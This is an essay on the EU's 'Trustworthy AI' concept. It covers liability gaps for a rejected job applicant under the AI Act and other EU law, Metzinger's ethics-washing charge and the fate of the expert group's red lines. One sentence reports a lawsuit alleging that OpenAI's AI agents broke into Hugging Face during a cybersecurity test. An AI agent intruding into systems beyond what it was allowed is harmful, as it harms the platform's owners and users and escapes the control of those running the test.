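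Suppose a logistics company uses software from an outside vendor to rank job applicants. The software marks people down for career gaps, which are more common among women because they more often stay at home with children. Lena is one of the best candidates, but she has a three-year gap. The software ranks her 140th out of 200, and the company emails her a rejection without anyone there having read her application.

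The Act treats most hiring software as high-risk and divides the duties between the provider (here the vendor) and the deployer (here the employer), with none falling on the software itself. The vendor must manage the risks, check the training data for bias, document the system, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The employer must follow the vendor's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs, and tell applicants that it is being used on them. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

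The authorities enforce most of these duties. Lena herself can complain to a regulator and ask the employer to explain what part the software played in the decision. The Act does not give her compensation.

The high-risk duties also do not yet apply in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July and deferred them for many systems, including AI used in employment. The new date for systems like the one that rejected Lena is 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator. VdA, a Portuguese law firm, gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products. Lena's right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk classification, so she probably cannot use it before December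 2027 either.

The delay seems to have little to do with trust. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) says officials discussed it in terms of "simplification" and competitiveness. Raposo thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mostly gave Brussels more time.

For now, Lena has to rely on older laws, which don't mention trustworthy AI. Under the EU's data protection regulation, an employer may leave a decision like this entirely to software only in limited circumstances. Even then, the employer must usually let the applicant contest the decision and have a person review it. The employer cannot easily avoid these rules by having a recruiter click "approve" on every ranking. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the company receiving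 it relies heavily on it.

Lena can also sue for sex discrimination. A rule that disadvantages women without a good justification is unlawful even if nobody intended that effect. In the Dekker case of 1990, about a pregnant applicant, the Court held that an employer's liability for discrimination in hiring does not depend on fault, so blaming the software is no defence.

Her main difficulty is proving discrimination, because she doesn't know how the software ranked her or who got the job. The employer has to disprove discrimination only if she first presents facts that suggest it. In the Meister case of 2012, the Court held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a refusal to disclose anything may count against the employer.

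### Liability for software

In 2022 the Commission proposed a law for problems of this kind, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. This would have helped Lena to bring a claim against the vendor. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

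The new Product Liability Directive remained in place. It treats software, including AI, as a product and the developer as its manufacturer. Manufacturers must pay for damage caused by a defect even if they were not at fault. When judges decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after the sale, which makes it hard for a developer to use the defence that the system changed by itself. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

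The directive would not help Lena, even if the software were newer. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. According to its recitals, discrimination and purely financial loss do not by themselves create liability. A patient whose scan the software misread would be in a better position than Lena if she could show that a defect had injured her.

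These laws have serious gaps, and Lena may well end up with nothing. But none of them assigns responsibility to the machine. If she loses, it is because she cannot prove her case, a duty has not yet taken effect, or the law does not cover her kind of loss. Legislators could have left the same gaps in a law on "reliable AI".

Outside Europe, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 because the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. It therefore seeks to hold OpenAI responsible for what its agents did.

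### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the EU conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. The Act sorts AI systems by how risky they are and sets conditions under which the risk is acceptable. A system that meets the conditions may go on the market, and the lawmakers treat it as trustworthy. But people's trust in an institution that uses AI comes in degrees, and it also depends on other things, such as their past experience of the institution. And mostly experts judge which risks are acceptable, rather than the people who bear them.

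In Lena's case, the vendor would have to do what it can to reduce bias, then decide how much remaining bias is acceptable. Vendors of hiring software generally check their own compliance. Suppose this vendor does so properly and the software still rejects some good candidates because of career gaps. The vendor can then say that it met every requirement, and the employer can say that it bought a compliant product and followed the instructions. Both are still people or companies, and discrimination law still applies to the employer. But each can defend what it did, and Lena's rejection looks like part of an error rate that somebody approved in advance.

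This seems to be the most plausible form of the worry about responsibility. It resembles Angel's complaint about measuring systems instead of companies, and Loriga also criticises the Act for focusing on technical compliance and leaving gaps in accountability. Because it doesn't require anyone to believe that software has a character or deserves blame, it is not really an objection to the word "trustworthy". Any scheme that certifies products, from toys to lifts, gives companies some protection of this kind, whatever the certificate is called.

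### Whether the wording changes whom people blame

Freiman was also worried about moral responsibility, and a phrase could affect public opinion without affecting the courts. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, by Ziv Epstein and colleagues (2020), provides some experimental evidence that wording can do this. The researchers studied reactions to a case like that of the AI-generated portrait that Christie's had sold for $432,500. They described the AI to some participants as a tool and to others as an agent. The description changed how human-like the AI seemed to participants and how they divided responsibility among those involved.

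This supports the general idea behind Freiman's argument, that people who see a machine as more human-like allocate responsibility differently. However, the experiment was about art, where there was more credit than blame to assign, and it compared "agent" with "tool". "Trustworthy" is a much weaker hint that something is a person. People also call brakes and ladders trustworthy, and they don't seem to hold them responsible for accidents.

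Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would tell people about Lena's rejection, call the software "trustworthy AI" for half of them and "reliable AI" for the other half, and ask how much they blame the software, the vendor and the employer. The critics predict that "trustworthy" would shift blame to the software. But it might equally shift blame to the vendor, since people tend to be angrier with a company that breaks a promise than with one that never made it.

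## Whether "Trustworthy AI" was marketing: the case of the deleted red lines

Metzinger thought the expert group's phrase "trustworthy AI" was meant to help companies sell products by promising that the products could be trusted. He also accused companies of using the debate on AI ethics to delay regulation. These are separate charges, because companies can use a slogan to sell products or lobby to delay laws without doing both.

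In slides for a talk at the European Parliament in March 2019, Metzinger defined "ethics washing" as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, postpone, avoid or deter regulation, or to substitute for it. The words "in order to" make the definition depend on motive, so a debate that a company starts to hold up a law is ethics washing even if it fails, while an honest debate that happens to hold up a law is not.

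Metzinger did not coin the term "ethics washing". Wagner (2018) had already used it in the subtitle of *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, with a note pointing to a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner described a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team who kept stressing how ethically the company behaved, while blaming the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. Wagner also criticised the EU's guidelines while they were still being planned. The Commission wanted to base them on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is already law, and Wagner asked why it did not simply call for the Charter to be implemented.

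Metzinger's favourite example was a $7.5 million gift from Facebook to the Technical University of Munich for a centre on AI ethics. The centre's head, Christoph Lütge, told Times Higher Education that it had no obligation to Facebook, and that "what counts for ethics is the outcome", whatever the company's motives. His reply doesn't refute a charge about motives, but it is reasonable to ask both what the people who weakened the guidelines wanted and what happened afterwards.

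### How the red lines disappeared

According to Metzinger's slides, 23 of the group's 52 members came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and only four were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta count 26 industry members because they include the lobby associations. They also found that the software company SAP had, in effect, three representatives: its own expert, the lobby association Digitaleurope, and the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic expert on data protection.

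Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online fashion shop Zalando, were responsible for drafting the red lines. After several workshops they had a list that included research on autonomous weapons, Chinese-style citizen scoring, in which the state rates people's general conduct, automated facial identification, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Since Bergmann worked for a company, industry helped draft the red lines as well as remove them.

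In the op-ed, Metzinger recalled that Ala-Pietilä gently asked whether the word "non-negotiable" could be removed, and that many industry representatives and other members who wanted a "positive vision" then insisted on deleting "red lines" too. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, gave Klöver and Fanta a similar account. She said that industry members, above all Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, played down the risks of AI, and that Bonefeld-Dahl made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Smuha, who defends the guidelines at length, does not deny these accounts.

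The red lines had probably lost most of their force by December 2018. The expert group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, published that month, lists the four topics under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", with a note that the members could not agree on how far they were concerns at all. The draft kept one firm prohibition elsewhere: "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government." The group dropped this sentence from the final version, which accepted scoring that is clearly justified, proportionate and fair.

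Metzinger's complaint that the final document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles is not quite right. Smuha quotes a passage in which the group calls certain rights and principles, such as human dignity, absolute, and says that a system should not go ahead as planned if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. Metzinger concedes the point about trade-offs in his slides. But almost any company can persuade itself that its product respects human dignity, so an absolute principle is less useful than a red line such as a ban on citizen scoring, which specifies what the company may not build.

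Smuha's main reply to the charge of industry control is that the group adopted the guidelines by consensus, so no faction could impose its views on the others. Every member also had the right to write a dissenting opinion, and nobody did, including Metzinger. However, a consensus rule also gives each faction something close to a veto, which the companies could use against a text with red lines in it.

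Some of the cuts came from outside industry. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the passage on long-term risks, which Metzinger had helped write, stayed in, and that little more than a footnote remained. Smuha confirms that members argued about the subject until the last hour of their last meeting, and says that divisions on the most controversial points often did not follow the stakeholder groups. Her examples are artificial general intelligence and the "principle of beneficence", not the red lines.

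Some members also had a respectable reason to keep prohibitions out of the guidelines. Hasselbalch, in *A human centric approach to AI*, called mass citizen scoring and autonomous weapons very serious problems, but thought they needed regulation, which is "more than an ethics guideline". She judged the negotiations a success. Hidvegi, another member, was less happy. *Laying down the law on AI*, which she co-wrote for her digital rights organisation, Access Now, supported the group's aims but called the process "misguided from the start" because of the group's composition. It asked the Commission to lay down red lines so that Trustworthy AI would not be "just an empty brand name".

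The members' accounts are good evidence that industry representatives wanted a softer document, but weaker evidence of ethics washing as Metzinger defined it, because they don't show whether those representatives hoped to delay legislation, disliked a negative tone, or agreed with Hasselbalch that bans belong in laws.

The guidelines themselves contain better evidence of marketing. *How empty is Trustworthy AI?* (Stamboliev and Christiaens, 2024) quotes the group's wish that producers "get a competitive advantage by embedding Trustworthy AI in their products and services". So the group openly meant the phrase to help sell European AI. But this was not only industry's idea. Hasselbalch writes that people described the ethical approach as a competitive advantage for Europe from the beginning, and that she had argued for it herself in a 2016 book.

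### What became of the four red lines

On 26 June 2019, 11 weeks after the guidelines, the same group published its policy recommendations for the EU and its member states. According to IIEA's *An EU Approach to AI*, these included a call to "define red lines", the words the group had deleted from the guidelines, and a caution against too much regulation. Smuha adds that the group wanted the EU to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns".

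The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It became law in 2024, and its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that violates them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The red line on citizen scoring fared best from Metzinger's point of view. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by an organisation that Dignum co-founded, puts a ban on mass scoring at the top of its list of the group's proposals. The Act now bans systems that score people over time on their social behaviour or personal traits, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to bad treatment disproportionate to their behaviour. The Commission's first proposal covered only public authorities, but the final ban covers companies too. What counts as disproportionate is still open to argument.

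The group's June report was vaguer about identifying people by their faces. Access Now's *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* welcomed the report's call for stronger limits on biometrics, but complained that its overriding aim was to get as many people as possible using AI as soon as possible. The Act bans the police from identifying people remotely in real time in public places, except to search for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, or to look for suspects in listed serious crimes. The police normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority to use these exceptions. The Act treats searching recorded footage as high-risk but allows it. These rules are a compromise between security and privacy, and Metzinger had wanted red lines to keep some uses of AI out of such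 compromises.

On AI that hides what it is, the group's December draft said that a human "always has to know" whether they are dealing with a machine. JURIST's *EU policy experts recommending limiting AI surveillance* (2019) describes the group's June proposal as "mandatory self-identification". The Act includes such a duty, which starts on 2 August 2026. Providers must design systems that talk to people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Some systems that the law authorises for detecting crime are exempt. The duty is not formally a prohibition, but it rules out most of what Metzinger and Bergmann wanted to rule out.

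The red line on autonomous weapons is the clear failure, since the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In the December draft, the group supported the European Parliament's call for a common legal position on these weapons, though it also noted that they might reduce civilian casualties. Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* reports that the group spoke out against lethal weapons in June.

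EU governments guard their control over defence and would probably have insisted on this exclusion anyway, so it would be unfair to blame the guidelines for it. The nearest thing to a red line is in a different law, which since 2021 has barred the European Defence Fund from funding the development of lethal autonomous weapons that could strike people without meaningful human control. National governments can still fund that development themselves.

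The EU has banned one of the four practices in most of its forms, restricted another and required disclosure for a third. If the charge is that ethics replaced regulation, it turned out to be false for these three. Metzinger wrote in the op-ed that, realistically, only the next Commission could draw convincing red lines, and to a large extent it did. His prediction was good, but the outcome counts against his gloomier view that the ethics debate was only decoration.

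Metzinger's criticism may also have helped improve the guidelines. Smuha reports that some commenters on the draft suspected ethics washing, and that the group responded by setting up a small legal task force to review the text. The task force separated legal from ethical duties more clearly and restated that the guidelines were not meant to replace or deter regulation.

### Whether the guidelines caused delay

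Ethics washing can succeed merely by delaying a law. Almost six years passed between the guidelines and the first prohibitions, and during that time companies could legally do things that are now banned.

Klöver and Fanta report that the group stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 because it feared that the guidelines would not be ready in time. This suited Digitaleurope, whose members saw little need for stricter laws. The interruption left less time to discuss the law, but the group still delivered its recommendations in June 2019, as the Commission wanted.

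The later delays are harder to connect to the guidelines. Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the Commission, had promised to propose legislation in her first 100 days, which ended in March 2020. The Commission published its White Paper by then but took another year to propose the Act. EU laws are often slow even without an ethics debate beforehand. The General Data Protection Regulation, for example, began to apply more than six years after the Commission proposed it.

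The dates alone don't prove that the guidelines delayed a law or that companies intended them to. Proving the delay would require evidence that the Commission would otherwise have proposed a law sooner, and something like internal letters or minutes from the lobby associations would be needed to show intent. But the dates don't clear the companies either, because the Act might have come earlier, or with fewer exceptions, if the group had demanded firm prohibitions in April 2019.

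In *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a reply to Smuha, Molavi Vasse’i (2019) made a different complaint about delay, calling the guidelines a "procrastination of effective law enforcement". The Act does not answer this complaint either, because authorities could have enforced data protection law against AI companies in 2019 without waiting for new legislation.

### How the phrase spread

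The phrase spread beyond the EU. In May 2019 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, used it in its own principles for AI, which 42 countries adopted. Smuha notes that several members of the EU's group also sat on the OECD's. In June the G20 declared its support for principles drawn from the OECD's, and the signatories included China and Russia. Metzinger and Bergmann had aimed one of their red lines at citizen scoring in China. Since China supported the G20 principles, they evidently did not include that red line.

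*Trust in AI Ethics* (Reinhardt, 2023) summarises Reinhardt's 2022 study of about 120 guidelines. The guidelines link trustworthiness to reliability, explanation, privacy, lawfulness, sustainability and much else, and no single principle appears in all of them. They also differ on who should be trusted and by whom, and they rarely mention whether an AI system could have a military use. Reinhardt concludes that the notion is so overloaded that it has become a buzzword nobody can put into practice. She suggests that society may need institutions for distrust, such as compulsory audits, more than additional trust.

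Stamboliev and Christiaens think the vagueness has a purpose. They call "Trustworthy AI" an "empty signifier", a term from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau for a word whose meaning stays open so that groups with different aims can unite behind it. One of their examples is "sustainability", which supporters of green growth and supporters of no growth can both campaign for. Similarly, lawyers, ethicists and engineers could each find what they wanted in "lawful, ethical and robust". On this reading, the phrase made an agreement among 52 people possible, and later a law, so it is not the nonsense Metzinger thought it was.

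But Stamboliev and Christiaens argue that industry leads this coalition. They say the group treated more AI as inevitable and ethics as a "fire extinguisher" for dealing with the damage afterwards. It discussed conflicts between ethical principles, but not the conflict between ethics and profit, as when a company uses a biased program to sort job applications because it is cheap. They also object that the group addressed its checklist to managers. This last point is weak, because a self-assessment for companies has to address companies. The point about profit is much stronger, and one can accept it without believing that anybody planned the imbalance, since a text can favour industry simply because half of the people negotiating it came from there.

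More recent work has not settled on a meaning for "trustworthy AI". *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), based on discussions among the heads of research institutes at George Washington University, finds four worldviews behind the phrase: trust as something to measure, as a relationship or social contract, as a question of power, and as a matter of everyday checking. Bareis, in *The trustification of AI*, complains that the EU's whole regulatory framework lacks a definition of trust, and that the AI Act instead presents trust as a European selling point. This supports the milder version of Metzinger's charge, that the phrase works as a brand, and the charge applies to a binding law as much as to voluntary guidelines.

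Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that technology companies engage in ethics washing, but warns that criticism of it has encouraged people to trivialise ethics and moral philosophy. Metzinger did not trivialise ethics himself. In his slides he asked for 12.5% of AI investment to go to a European ethics centre and a network across the universities. But someone who has learned from him that companies use ethics to avoid the law could easily conclude that ethics is useless, even though the red lines came out of ethics workshops, and would then have trouble explaining why citizen scoring should be illegal.
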